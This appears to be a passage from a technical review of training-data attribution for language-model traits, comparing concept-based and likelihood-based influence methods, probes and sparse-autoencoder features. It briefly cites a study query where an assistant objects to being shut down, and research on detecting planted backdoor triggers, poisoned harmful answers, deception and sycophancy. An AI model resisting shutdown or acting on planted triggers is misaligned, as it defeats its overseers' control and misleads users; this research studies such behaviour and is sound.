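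The two probes also used different information. The OLMo 2 probe compared the accepted and rejected responses, which removed much of the topic's effect. Ordinary fine-tuning data has no rejected response, so the OLMo 3 probe scored the whole document, including its topic. Projection difference would have provided a comparison.

The judge's instructions may have contributed to its failure on the broad behaviours. Rosser and Lee told it to disregard a document's topic and look for indirect signs such as deference, hedging and uncritical reasoning, and said that most ordinary coding responses should score zero. If thousands of documents scored zero, their order would be arbitrary, and removing a quarter of the data could include many of them. When the behaviour was validating feelings, the judge might also have ranked a deferential answer about code above a consoling one. They refined the prompt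 on 100 documents by comparing the judge's scores with those of Claude Opus 4.6. This comparison can show whether the judge reads documents as a stronger judge would, but not whether it finds the documents that change the model.

When both methods work, as they did for refusal, the probe's lower cost is a reason to prefer it. In the OLMo 3 study, the judge was the most expensive attribution method, followed by EK-FAC, but retraining took more time and money than any of the attribution methods.

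## How far a concept target frees attribution from wording

Kowal and colleagues argue that attributing a single response to the training data tends to return examples that share its words, while using a concept target returns examples that share its meaning. Apart from the retraining results, their evidence for the claim about concept targets is mostly the feature lists for one question about revenge. Other studies suggest this contrast is overstated. In large models, attribution with a likelihood target can return related text in another language, and wording still affects attribution to a concept.

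### Older evidence of lexical bias

Kowal and colleagues cite two earlier studies. Xiaochuang Han and colleagues found in 2020 that the most influential examples in language tasks often share many words with the test input. When Ekin Akyürek and colleagues traced facts to training data in 2022, influence methods often did no better than BM25, a standard search formula that scores a document by how many of the query's words it contains and gives rare words more weight.

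The second result is weaker evidence of lexical bias than it seems. A text that states a fact usually contains the names involved, so a word search such as BM25 is good at finding it. An influence method that only matched words would have done about as well, so a method that did worse must have been ranking texts by something else.

One older method depended on shared words because it used only the gradients of the word embeddings, the table in which a model looks up a vector for each token. Training on a text changes only the rows for its own tokens, so two texts without a common token would have no influence on each other. *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence* (2022) points out that many models add the same start and end tokens to every input, and that the gradients of these tokens reflect the meaning of the whole text. In one example where the sentences shared no other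 words, the similarity was 1.15 for sentences with related meanings and −0.05 for unrelated ones.

Sindlinger and colleagues have since measured the bias in a setting where they knew which sentences mattered. They trained small GPT-2-style models with and without the sentences that contained a grammatical construction or supported a fact. They kept the test queries that only the model trained on those sentences got right, and checked whether attribution with a likelihood target ranked those sentences highly.

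The rankings favoured sentences that repeated words from the query. For reflexive pronouns such as "himself", fewer than 3% of the retrieved examples of the construction used a different form from the query. For words such as "anymore" and "ever", which normally need a negation, about 30% did. For facts, two thirds of the top-ten sentences mentioned only one of the fact's two names, and 19% mentioned both.

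But the rankings reflected more than shared words. BM25, a word-search method, found reflexives perfectly and matched the best influence method on one type of question, but did worse on the other two constructions and on facts. Many retrieved sentences were relevant even though they lacked the construction. "The boy hurt his knee", for example, could help a model learn "the boy hurt himself". *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (Sindlinger et al., 2026) reports that removing the 60,000 most influential sentences without a given construction lowered accuracy more than removing the same number of random sentences. Some of this indirect evidence therefore affects what the model learns.

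### Paraphrase and translation with a likelihood target

Grosse and colleagues found in 2023 that lexical bias depended on model size. One query was a response in which an assistant objected to being shut down. In a model with 810 million parameters, the 20 most influential texts all shared short phrases with the response, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its subject. In a model with 52 billion parameters, the top texts shared few words with the response. They included a scene with the computer Hal from a science-fiction novel and a story about a man close to death in a desert.

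They also used the problem about Natalia's clips, which later appeared in Kowal and colleagues' mathematics data. The smaller model's top texts included a legal document about the clips that hold up an elevator. The larger model's top texts included a worked calculation of the average number of friends in a group.

Grosse and colleagues took the ten most influential English texts for each of two English queries and measured their influence on Korean and Turkish translations of the queries. This influence was close to zero in the smallest model, grew with model size, and was clearly visible at 52 billion parameters. The target was always the likelihood of a response, so attribution can cross languages without a concept target. However, the test was small, and they didn't check whether other texts would have outranked these ten for the translated queries.

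Paraphrase had a less predictable effect. The researchers invented a fact, "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff", and measured the influence of reworded versions. Rewording made little difference as long as the meaning stayed the same and Pfaff's name came last. When his name came first, the influence fell to about the level of a sentence that included his name but not the presidency. So a text can have the same meaning and nearly the same words as the query and still get little credit for the fact.

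Grosse and colleagues also computed influence separately for the lower, middle and upper thirds of the 52-billion-parameter model. Matches from the middle layers were the most thematic, while those from the lower and upper layers tended to share phrases with the query. For a query about measuring inflation that ended in "Consumer Price Index", the most influential text for the middle layers discussed several other economic indicators and did not contain the phrase.

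Part of Concept Influence's advantage may come from leaving out the layers after the one where it measures the concept. In Qwen2.5-7B these are the last eight of 28, which are among the layers where wording seems to matter most. Restricting the ordinary influence function to the layers Concept Influence uses would show how much of the improvement comes from leaving out the later layers and how much from the concept direction.

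Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, tested paraphrase more systematically on a model with 1.2 billion parameters. They had GPT-4o-mini reword both the prompt and the response of 988 fine-tuning examples. They then compared the loss gradient of each reworded version with those of the original and the four other examples that shared the most words with the reworded version. The original had the most similar gradient 99.3% of the time. But when the model wrote its own response to the reworded prompt, this fell to 21.8%, hardly above the 20% expected by chance.

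The second result is less surprising than it looks. The model may have given a different answer from the one in the training data, in which case the original need not be the most influential example. There is also a mathematical reason to expect a weak signal. If a model samples a response y to a prompt x from its own probabilities, the gradient of the log-likelihood is zero on average:

Σ_y p(y | x; θ) ∇log p(y | x; θ) = ∇ Σ_y p(y | x; θ) = ∇1 = 0

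The probabilities of all possible responses add up to one, so no change in the parameters can make all of them more likely. The gradient for a single sampled response therefore reflects how that response differs from the others the model could have given. Some of that difference is in content, but in a long response much of it is likely to be in wording.

Likelihood gradients tend to cancel across a model's own outputs, which is a weakness because most attributions start from those outputs. The gradient of a concept score does not have this tendency. Kowal and colleagues partly avoided the problem even for their ordinary influence function by using the most "evil" responses instead of a random sample, but each of these few responses still had its own incidental words.

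Another remedy is to contrast responses. *Steering by Influence* (2026) pairs each prompt with one completion that shows the concept and one that doesn't, contrasts their gradients, scales each result to the same length and averages over many prompts. This still uses likelihoods, as Paulo and colleagues' harm-weighted target does, but what the completions share tends to cancel. Sindlinger and colleagues also needed a contrast for two of the four constructions in their grammar tests. Ranking by the influence on a correct sentence alone was not enough, so they subtracted the influence on an incorrect counterpart.

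### How likelihood influence crosses languages

Ren, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Dynamics of Continual Learning*, explain how a likelihood target can connect texts that share no words. Suppose the model takes a small training step on one token, and we want to know how this changes the log-probability of another token in a different text. Let g be the gradient of a token's log-probability with respect to the model's output scores. It pushes the correct token's score up and every other token's down, in proportion to the probability the model gave it. Let h be the final activation and R the output matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The change is roughly proportional to

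(g₁ · g₂)(h₁ · h₂) + (Rᵀg₁ · Rᵀg₂) s

where s measures how similar the two contexts are across the layers, including how many tokens they share. The first term is large mainly when both texts predict the same token. The second can be large for different tokens if their rows in R are similar. The English "dog" and the French "chien" have nothing in common as vocabulary entries, but a multilingual model may give them similar rows. Training on one can then make the other more likely.

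To test this, Ren and colleagues took English questions from GSM8K and MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test, and translated them into Chinese, French, Korean and Spanish. They used the 1.5-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to measure how often each method matched an English question with its translations.

| Ranking method | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| Embedding similarity | 12.5% | 8.5% |
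| DataInf (influence function) | 41.9% | 7.0% |
| LESS (gradient similarity) | 46.9% | 14.0% |
| HyperINF (influence function) | 69.4% | 37.0% |
| First term only | 48.8% | 44.5% |
| Both terms | 62.5% | 60.0% |

Adding the second term improved results on both datasets. Ren and colleagues say that using both terms markedly outperforms the gradient-based methods, but HyperINF did better on MMLU. The first term alone also did fairly well, probably because translation leaves some tokens unchanged, such as the numbers in a mathematics problem. All of these methods use likelihoods, and all were far better than chance except DataInf on GSM8K. The gap between the two influence functions, HyperINF and DataInf, is larger than many of the differences that researchers attribute to the choice of target.

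These tests measure whether a method can find a matching text, not whether training on that text would change the response. They also don't test a concept target, so they can't show whether one would work better on translated text.

### Separating red from triangle

A study of image models compares the two kinds of target directly. Park, Lai and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-TRAK*, adapted TRAK to diffusion models, which create an image by starting from random noise and removing it in steps. At each step, a network predicts the noise in the current image x, given a description c. The researchers compare this prediction with the prediction for a description c₋ that leaves out the concept:

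Δ = ε(x; c) − ε(x; c₋)

For example, c might be "pencil drawing of Pikachu" and c₋ "pencil drawing". They then define a loss that pulls the prediction a little further in the direction Δ, with Δ held fixed:

L = |[ε(x; c) + λΔ]_fixed − ε(x; c)|²

The gradient of this loss is −2λ times the gradient of Δ · ε(x; c), so lowering the loss raises Δ · ε(x; c). This dot product has the same form as the concept score v · h, with Δ as the direction and the noise prediction in place of a hidden activation. Δ also resembles a steering direction, because adding more of it while the model generates an image strengthens the concept. But Δ comes from the network's output instead of a hidden layer, and it differs for every image and noise level.

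For a test with known answers, the researchers trained a model on red and blue triangles and circles, but no red triangles. The model could still draw one by combining what it had learned from red circles and blue triangles. They generated red triangles and asked which training images were responsible for the shape and which for the colour. The score was the share of the top ten training images that had the relevant concept. They ran a similar test on photographs of faces from CelebA-HQ, leaving out smiling men with glasses.

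| Generated image and concept | Concept-TRAK | DAS | D-TRAK | TRAK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red triangle, shape | 0.80 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Red triangle, colour | 0.90 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.30 |
| Red triangle, average | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| Faces, combination absent from training | 0.97 | 0.67 | 0.30 | 0.60 |
| Faces, combinations present in training | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.50 | 0.84 |

DAS, D-TRAK and TRAK attribute the image as a whole, so they give the same ranking regardless of concept. Concept-TRAK gives a separate ranking for each concept, and both of its rankings for the red triangle were mostly right. This is good evidence that a concept target can separate properties that appear together in the output.

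However, the size of the gap is misleading. No training image was both red and a triangle, so each image could match the shape or the colour but not both, and a single ranking could average at most 0.50. DAS and D-TRAK reached that limit. In the face test, a training image could have at most two of the three attributes, so the limit was two thirds, which DAS also reached. On combinations that did occur in training, where this limit doesn't apply, DAS was slightly ahead of Concept-TRAK.

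A fairer comparison would also tell the older methods which concept is in question. For example, one could generate a red triangle and a blue triangle, subtract the blue triangle's influence scores from the red one's, and check whether red training images rank highest. The measure also gives a method credit for finding images that show a concept, whether or not they influenced the model, so a classifier that recognised triangles would get a perfect score for shape without estimating any influence.

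### How much of the gain came from the target

Concept-TRAK differs from TRAK in more than its target. In another experiment, Park, Lai and colleagues taught an image model a new word from a few example images, generated pictures with that word, and tried to find the examples among 100,000 other images. They added their changes to TRAK one at a time and measured recall, the share of cases where the examples ranked in the top ten.

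| Change, added in this order | Recall | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| None (TRAK) | 0.040 | – |
| Concept target | 0.261 | 0.221 |
| Different loss for the training images | 0.335 | 0.074 |
| Noisy images computed without random sampling | 0.564 | 0.229 |
| Gradients scaled to equal length at each noise level | 0.955 | 0.391 |

The concept target accounts for about a quarter of the total gain and the final scaling step for more than two fifths. These shares depend on the order in which the changes were added, since a change may help more once others are in place. The experiment, which used only 48 samples, did not test the last three changes without the concept target, so it's unclear how much they alone would have improved ordinary TRAK.

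Training on the example images also updated only the new word's vector and left the model's other parameters frozen. Like the red-triangle test, then, this one shows that a method can match a concept to its source images, but not that it can predict the effect of removing those images from training.

### Comparing activations without a concept target

Concept Influence's two shortcuts also change more than the target, because they compare activations instead of parameter gradients. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Where Did It Go Wrong?*, make the second change without the first. Their method, RepT, gives each training and test example a signature with two parts:

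signature = [h at the last token of the prompt, ∇ₕL at the first token of the response]

The first part of RepT's signature for an example summarises the text the model has processed. The second is the gradient of the ordinary output loss with respect to the activation, which shows how the activation must change to make the response more likely. The score is the cosine similarity between the signatures of the training and test examples. RepT uses only one undesirable response, with no probe or concept direction.

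The researchers fine-tuned three language models on ordinary instructions mixed with a small amount of planted data, then checked whether RepT ranked the planted examples highest. They scored the rankings by the area under the precision-recall curve, where 1 is perfect.

| Planted data | Share of the dataset | RepT | Best other method for each model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests with compliant answers | 5% | 0.997–1.000 | 0.591–0.728 |
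| A trigger, "TY", that changes the response's sentiment | 5% | 1.000 | 0.050–0.113 |
| False answers that replace silver (Ag) with sodium (Na) | 10% | 0.988–0.998 | 0.588–0.723 |

Near-perfect retrieval therefore doesn't require a concept target. When projection difference or vector filter beats a parameter-gradient method, the improvement may come from working with activations rather than from the concept target. Schoenegger and Roth compared 12 attribution methods and likewise found that different families capture only partly overlapping notions of influence.

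RepT's results don't show that using activations makes attribution independent of wording, though. Every example with the trigger contained the same string, so a text search would have found them all. The false answers shared "Na" with the test responses, and when Li and colleagues measured the influence of individual training tokens in one case, "Na" stood out. The harmful answers probably had similar openings, which would matter for a method that uses only the first token of the response. The researchers also didn't retrain the models without the examples RepT found. A harder test would use planted examples of one behaviour in different languages and formats, with no common trigger.

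### Where wording still enters

Concept Influence still depends on the query text. In the one-layer example, a flattering reply to an unrelated kind of text got no credit for flattery on the query. Activations can also reflect wording more than meaning. *On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (2026) tests whether a model represents a sentence as closer to its paraphrase or to a sentence with similar words and a different meaning. The sentence with similar words is sometimes closer, in both pretrained and instruction-tuned models.

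Habibi and colleagues give some idea of how much the choice of queries can matter, although they measured influence on regression coefficients, not on a concept score. Their influence rankings for two sets of harmful prompts had a correlation of 0.86 with each other, and correlations of 0.63 to 0.72 with the rankings for a set that also included harmless prompts. The queries differed in subject as well as wording, so these results don't isolate the effect of wording. An investigator could test that effect by keeping the concept direction fixed, translating the queries and comparing the rankings, then repeating the comparison with a likelihood target.

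Vector filter and projection difference don't use a query, but they still depend on the texts that researchers used to find the direction. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) illustrates two ways to find a direction. The first puts a single word into the prompt "Tell me about [word]" and subtracts the average activation for a baseline set of words. The result may represent the word itself as much as the concept. The second takes the difference of means between 20 sentences that express a concept and 20 that express a contrasting one. This cancels only the wording that both groups share. If most of the flattering sentences contain "brilliant" or end in an exclamation mark and the contrasting ones don't, the direction will partly reflect those features, and any ranking based on it will too.

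Length and format still affect attribution through the training examples. A concept target changes only the query side of the influence function, so the training side is still the gradient of a loss on particular tokens. Suppose a 5-token fragment and a 50-token passage each contain one relevant token, and every token's gradient has norm 1 and is perpendicular to the others. The similarity between each text's gradient and the relevant token's gradient then depends on how we combine the token gradients.

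| Way of scoring the text | 5 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Dot product, loss summed over tokens | 1 | 1 |
| Dot product, loss averaged over tokens | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| Cosine similarity | 0.45 | 0.14 |

Averaging the loss strongly favours short texts. Li and colleagues found that gradients of the averaged loss were larger for short responses. Cosine similarity, a common remedy for differences in gradient size, reduces this preference without removing it. Sindlinger and colleagues scaled gradients to equal size and still found that 22% of the top sentences for facts were fragments without a finite verb, such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." Summing the loss avoids this bias but gives long texts more chances to include something relevant.

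Kim and colleagues found that loss gradients are sensitive to format, so format can have a similar effect. If most of the flattering replies in a dataset are short and the neutral ones are long lists, a ranking could separate them by length or layout. Comparing flattering and neutral replies of similar length and format would reveal this, whichever target the investigator used.

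## What an imperfect concept reading does to the attribution

An attribution to a concept score explains whatever the score measures, so an error in reading the concept carries over to the ranking of the training data. The direction may partly represent something other than the concept, or training may have changed which direction represents it. A dictionary feature may not activate on the query, and a probe may detect something that has no effect on what the model writes. Each of these problems has a remedy, but some of the remedies conflict.

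### A tilted direction

The one-layer example shows how wrong the concept direction can be before the ranking changes. Example B pushed only towards flattery, example A pushed only towards talk about customers, and both had an overlap of 1 with the query. With the correct direction, v = (1, 0), B scored 1 and A scored 0. Tilting the direction towards customers by an angle t gives v = (cos t, sin t), so B scores cos t and A scores sin t.

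| Tilt | Score of B (flattery) | Score of A (customers) |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 1 | 0 |
| 30° | 0.87 | 0.50 |
| 45° | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| 60° | 0.50 | 0.87 |

The ranking flips when the tilt exceeds 45 degrees. The likelihood target in the same example used the direction (0.6, 0.8), which is tilted 53 degrees, so it ranked A first.

The threshold is 45 degrees only because the two pushes are equally strong. If A pushed twice as hard, it would overtake B at about 27 degrees. But if v tilts towards something that none of the training examples affect, every score shrinks by the same factor and the ranking stays the same. The harm therefore depends on the training data as well as on the angle.

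A correlated concept can easily cause such a tilt. Suppose an investigator computes v as a difference of means, and 80% of the flattering texts mention customers but only 20% of the neutral ones do. If flattery adds 1 to the first entry of the activation and mentioning customers adds 1 to the second, the difference of means is (1, 0.6), a tilt of 31 degrees. If mentioning customers adds 2, the difference is (1, 1.2), a tilt of 50 degrees, which is enough to flip the ranking. Length, tone or formatting can have the same effect. A trained probe can correct for this if its data contains enough texts with one property but not the other, but it cannot separate two properties that always occur together.

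The obvious remedy is to choose texts that break the correlation. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) tested truthfulness probes on models playing characters whose views contradict the facts. Several existing probes failed, and further tests suggested that they had partly learned to detect compliance instead of truth. A new probe, trained to avoid such confounds, was the only one whose AUC stayed at or above 0.90 on each of three models. It also scored perfectly on three datasets designed to separate truth from other properties, such as how likely a statement is. But this remedy works only for confounds that someone has thought of.

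### Whether a direction carries over to new text

Vector filter applies v to the training texts, and Concept Influence applies it to the query texts. The investigator usually finds v using other texts, often written for that purpose, so v has to generalize to new texts.

Stacey, Orgad and colleagues (2026), in *A Robust Evaluation of Probe Robustness*, trained more than 2,000 probes to predict whether a model's answer is correct. They scored each probe on how well it identified unreliable answers, with 0 for chance and 1 for the best possible result. The table gives a simple probe's scores on Llama 3.1 8B, averaged over three short-answer datasets.

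| Data used to train the probe | Probe on a middle layer | Probe on the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| Same dataset as the test | 0.63 | 0.54 |
| Many other datasets, including some with the same task | 0.46 | 0.26 |
| One other dataset with the same task | 0.26 | −0.12 |
| Several datasets with a different task | 0.35 | −0.14 |
| One dataset with a different task | 0.32 | 0.18 |

The probability the model assigned to its own answer, which requires no probe, scored 0.57 throughout. For long answers, the probes' scores on new data were mostly close to zero. A probe trained separately on each dataset could still perform well, so the activations contained the information, but their relation to correctness seems to have changed between datasets. The choice of layer mattered much more on new data than on familiar data. High accuracy on held-out texts from the same source is therefore a weak reason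 to trust a direction as an attribution target.

Sycophancy, one of the traits that Kowal and colleagues traced, seems to have this problem too. *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (Mahadik and Skapars, 2026) compared probes across five datasets of sycophancy and five of deception, using Llama 3.2 3B. The sycophancy datasets fell into two clusters, and probes worked well within a cluster but poorly across clusters. A direction taken from one cluster may therefore miss training examples that teach the other kind of sycophancy.

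Mahadik and Skapars reduced the problem by restricting the directions a probe can use. They had the model answer questions as various characters, such as a flatterer or a blunt adviser, averaged its activations for each character, and trained probes on only the three directions in which these averages varied most. This improved transfer between most pairs of datasets but sometimes made a probe worse on its own dataset. The right directions can be hard to find. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* (2026) ranked directions by their usefulness on the original data and on the new data, but neither ranking recovered the set that transferred.

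*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the similarity between two probes' directions predicts how well one works on the other's data, with an R² of at least 0.95, so comparing directions gives some warning of failure. The measure is a cosine that accounts for how activations vary, because two directions can differ a lot where activations hardly vary and still give similar scores. Attribution also depends on how the training examples push the activations, which this measure leaves out.

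Good transfer can also be misleading. In *Rift* (2026), probes for lies about one subject detected lies about two other subjects with an AUC of 1.000 in all six combinations. But all the lies followed the same template, so the probes may have detected the template. A stricter test would change the format as well as the subject.

### A concept that moves during training

Even a correct direction can become outdated during training. Suppose the average activations of flattering and neutral texts differ by a vector of length 1 that points along the concept direction v. Training then rotates this difference by 60 degrees without changing its length. Its projection onto v falls to cos 60° = 0.5, half the original score. With a probe refitted to the retrained model, the score is still 1 because the probe uses the new direction.

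The fixed reading measures how much of the concept remains along the old direction, which matters if later layers still respond to that direction, while the refitted reading measures how well the retrained model still separates the two kinds of text. Neither measures behaviour. The model may flatter as much as before if its later layers have adapted to the rotation, in which case the fixed reading overstates the loss. If they haven't adapted, the model may flatter less, and the refitted reading doesn't show the change. A refitted probe can also use its own training data to make up for what was removed from the model's, as may have happened in Konz and colleagues' image study.

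An influence function covers only tiny changes, so the two readings agree as long as v comes from the same model as the gradients. Let Δ(θ) be the difference between the average activations of a fixed set of flattering texts and a fixed set of neutral ones, and let v be Δ divided by its length. The refitted reading is |Δ(θ)| and the fixed reading is v · Δ(θ). For a small change dΔ, both change by v · dΔ. A small rotation moves Δ at a right angle to v, so it affects neither reading.

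The readings diverge if v comes from an earlier model. If the concept has since turned 60 degrees away from v, a training example that strengthens the concept in its new direction gets half the credit it should. An example that only turns the concept back towards v gets a positive score, even though the model separates the two kinds of text no better than before. Refitting v on the model that supplies the gradients fixes this, but the texts used for refitting may introduce new confounds.

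There is some evidence on how far directions move during pretraining. In *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026) computed persona vectors for four traits (evil, sycophantic, impolite and humorous) at 17 points during the pretraining of OLMo 3 7B. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining. The earliest had a cosine of only about 0.3 with the final vectors, an angle of about 73 degrees. Vectors from neighbouring points remained similar throughout, and most of the movement happened early.

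Many of the early vectors could still steer the finished chat model, although later ones usually worked better. This is consistent with the 45-degree threshold because steering can tolerate a less accurate vector than ranking can. An early vector with a cosine of 0.3 is 0.3 times the final direction plus about 0.95 times some unrelated direction. Adding enough of it to the activations can still produce the trait. In a ranking, however, a training example that pushes by 1 along the final direction scores 0.3, while one that pushes by 0.4 along the unrelated direction scores 0.38 and ranks higher. A vector that passes a steering test may therefore still rank training data poorly.

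The content of a trait can change along with its direction. In the responses used to compute the "evil" vector, cruelty for its own sake became more common early in pretraining. Prompts written as character descriptions, dialogues and stories all gave vectors that could make the model more "evil", but they brought out different aspects of the trait.

Results were broadly similar in a second model, Apertus 8B, except that "evil" vectors from before 13 trillion tokens of pretraining had almost no effect on its chat version. Training after pretraining can also reorganise a concept. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* reports that such training increased the separation between sycophantic lying and other kinds of untruth. Before reusing an old direction, an investigator should at least compare it with a refitted one.

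### Dictionary features that vary, split or fall silent

The features of a sparse autoencoder depend on how the dictionary was made. Leask and colleagues (2025), cited in the survey by Shi and colleagues, trained two dictionaries of the same size from different random seeds. For 94% of the features in the first, the second contained a feature with a cosine of at least 0.7. But a cosine of 0.7 allows an angle of just over 45 degrees, which was enough to reverse the ranking in the one-layer example. Changing the dictionary's size can also change the features, for example by replacing one broad feature with several narrower ones.

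Such splitting need not reflect anything in the model. In *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2024) studied how GPT-2 Small completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a book to". The names can appear in only two orders, but their autoencoders often split this property into many features without a clear meaning. They reproduced the effect on artificial data with only two true features. On that data, as Shi and colleagues describe, a dictionary with 1,000 features scored better on the training objective than the best one with two.

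If a dictionary splits flattery into separate features for business plans and poems, targeting one of them will miss much of the relevant training data. The investigator can add up the features' strengths and use the sum as the measurement function, but must first find all of them, which is difficult when most have no obvious interpretation.

A general feature can also fall silent where a more specific one takes over, which researchers call absorption. Suppose a dictionary has one feature for flattery and another for flattery about business plans. Training an autoencoder penalises the total strength of active features, so it is cheaper to let the specific feature represent both on texts about business plans. Let g be 1 when a text contains flattery, and let s be 1 when it contains flattery about a business plan. The strength of the general feature might then be

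z = ReLU(g − 1.2s)

The feature's value z is 1 on a flattering reply to a poet, but ReLU(1 − 1.2) = 0 on a flattering reply to a business plan. The feature's gradient is therefore zero for a query about a business plan, and so is every influence score, even though the query is full of flattery.

Partial absorption can distort the ranking of training examples even when the feature stays active. With z = ReLU(g − 0.5s), the feature still has an activation of 0.5 on the query. But if one training example raises both g and s by 1 and another raises only g by 1, the first scores 0.5 and the second scores 1. The first example, which taught the model to flatter people about business plans, gets less credit even though the query is about a business plan.

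Shi and colleagues give an example of absorption from Gemma 2 2B. A feature that responds to words beginning with S does not activate on "short", but a feature for that word does. Removing the "short" feature sharply lowered the score of the correct first letter. In a wider test on first-letter spelling, average absorption rates reached about 35% and rose with the size of the dictionary. It is unclear how common absorption is for traits such as flattery.

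Using only queries on which the feature is active avoids the zero gradient, but it excludes texts where another feature has absorbed the concept. The linear score inside the ReLU always has a gradient, so it can be used instead. However, a training example that raises this score from −5 to −4 then gets credit for strengthening the feature, even though the feature stays off. Using the feature's output direction also avoids the ReLU, but that direction can differ from the one that determines when the feature is active.

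If the investigator already knows which concept to trace, a labelled direction may be the better choice. Shi and colleagues report that linear probes and differences of means detected concepts better than dictionary features in a comparison on 500 concepts. Dictionaries are more useful for suggesting concepts nobody thought to label. A labelled direction also brings back the problem of confounds in the labelled texts.

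### Concepts that the model represents but does not use

Tiwari and colleagues measured how much a truth probe and a model rely on the same features. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to answer factual questions deceptively with "True" or "False". They then ranked the features of a sparse autoencoder twice, by how closely each aligned with the probe and by how sensitive the model's answer was to each. Only about 12% of the top features were the same in both rankings.

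When 16 features that ranked highly on both lists were removed from the activations, 13% of the answers changed. Removing 54 changed 27%. Removing an equally large set of features that ranked highly only for the probe changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. Yet removing the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading about five times as much as removing the shared ones. The gap in behaviour was smaller on held-out data, where removing the shared features changed 12.2% of the answers and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%.

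Giving weight to unused features affects attribution in the same way as tilting v. Training examples that change those features rise in the ranking, even if removing the examples would hardly affect the model's answers. The same applies to regressions such as the one Habibi and colleagues used, which also predicted refusals poorly.

More data of the same kind would not solve this. Guo and colleagues prove that activations and outputs on ordinary prompts generally cannot determine what an intervention would do. An edit can move an activation in a direction in which it never varies naturally, so two models that behave identically on every ordinary prompt can respond differently to the edit. In an example they chose afterwards to illustrate this, Gemma 2 9B gave "Turkish" a probability of 0.349 as the language commonly spoken in Turkey. Removing the feature most strongly associated with the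 answer hardly changed that probability, but removing the feature ranked 23rd by association raised it to 0.403. The model's gradient closely predicted both results.

Researchers therefore often test a direction by steering with it. Dupre la Tour and Mossing at OpenAI used such tests to compare two ways of choosing dictionary features in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution* (2025). The first way picks the features whose activations differ most between a misbehaving model and a well-behaved one. The second uses what they call attribution, which here means attributing a response to internal features and not to training data. For a feature with output direction d, it is

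attribution = −(g · d)((a − ā) · d)

Here a is the activation at one token of the prompt, ā is the average activation over many prompts, and g is the gradient of the loss on the response with respect to a. The first factor, with its minus sign, measures how much moving along d would make the response more likely. The second measures how far the activation lies above its average in that direction. A feature needs both to get a high score, so a strongly active feature with no effect on the response scores zero. The researchers averaged this score over the prompt's tokens for a bad and a good response to the same prompt, and took the difference.

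The method was tested on a model fine-tuned to give false health information and on one that sometimes validated users' beliefs inappropriately. In both cases, more of the top 100 features chosen by attribution could steer a model towards or away from the behaviour, and their average effect was larger. This is a good reason to choose a concept direction by its effect on the output before tracing it to training data. However, the formula is a linear approximation and ignores the autoencoder's ReLU.

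The same feature ranked first for both behaviours. It responded to heated political writing, and steering with it made a model provocative and aggressive. A feature can therefore have a strong effect on a behaviour without representing the concept the investigator has in mind. Tracing this feature to training data might turn up political rants as well as bad health advice.

A direction that transfers well can also be worse for steering. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that general truth directions detect many kinds of untruth but steer the model less well than directions for particular kinds. One suggested explanation is that a general direction is a mixture of specific ones, and only the specific ones affect the output. An investigator may then have to run a separate attribution for each kind of untruth.

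A direction that steers a model well may still be a poor guide to what training does, as Vetter and colleagues found with features linked to emergent misalignment.

### Models whose predictions pass through concepts

Another approach is to build the concepts into the model. A concept-bottleneck model first predicts a set of named concepts from its input, then predicts the answer from those concepts alone. In the simplest form,

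c = σ(W₁x + b₁) and ŷ = W₂c + b₂

where x is a vector that represents the input, c the list of concept values, ŷ the prediction, and σ a nonlinear function. If a concept's weight in W₂ isn't zero, changing the concept changes the prediction, so the model cannot represent a named concept in c and then ignore it unless its weight is zero.

This structure would allow a useful division of influence. Take a single output with weights wⱼ, and leave out the constant. To first order, the effect of a training example on the prediction is

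influence on ŷ = Σⱼ wⱼ · (influence on cⱼ) + Σⱼ cⱼ · (influence on wⱼ)

The first sum measures how the example changed the concepts, and the second measures how it changed the model's use of them. A concept score in an ordinary language model measures only something like the first sum.

*CLIF* (Sun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) combines influence functions with concept-bottleneck models for restaurant reviews. The models predict a rating from concepts such as food, service and noise, but *CLIF* ranks training reviews using the loss on the final rating, which is an ordinary likelihood target.

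They also defined an influence score for each concept as the sensitivity of the prediction to the concept, multiplied by a factor that depends on the review but not on the concept. For any one review, the ranking of concepts therefore depends only on the sensitivities, which in the simple model above are the weights in W₂. An investigator can use the score to see which concepts matter to the prediction, but not which training reviews the model learned those concepts from.

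To test the method, Sun and colleagues gave 100 randomly chosen reviews wrong labels, then set those reviews' weights to zero. With Llama 3.2 3B, accuracy fell from 84.35% to 82.27% and then recovered to 84.32%. They conclude that influence functions can identify misleading examples. But they already knew which labels they had changed, so the recovery only shows that ignoring known errors helps.

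*Controllable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) comes closer to the division above because it treats the concept predictor and the label predictor as separate stages with separate losses. It uses influence functions to estimate how the model would change without particular training examples. In principle, an investigator could use this to trace an example's effect through each stage.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) notes that bottleneck models need costly concept labels for every training image and can have concept leakage, where concept values carry extra information about the answer. For example, a model could use small differences in its "service" value to encode something about the food. Training the two stages separately or allowing only yes/no concept values can reduce leakage, but neither helps an investigator explain a chat model already trained without a bottleneck.

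### What a retraining test can check

Most of the retraining tests on language models, including those of Kowal and colleagues, score the text that the retrained model writes. This avoids checking a concept score against itself, but it only tests whether the ranking found data that affects the behaviour. It doesn't test whether that data works through the internal concept. For example, a direction that tracks compliance instead of the intended concept could still find examples whose removal makes a model less harmful.

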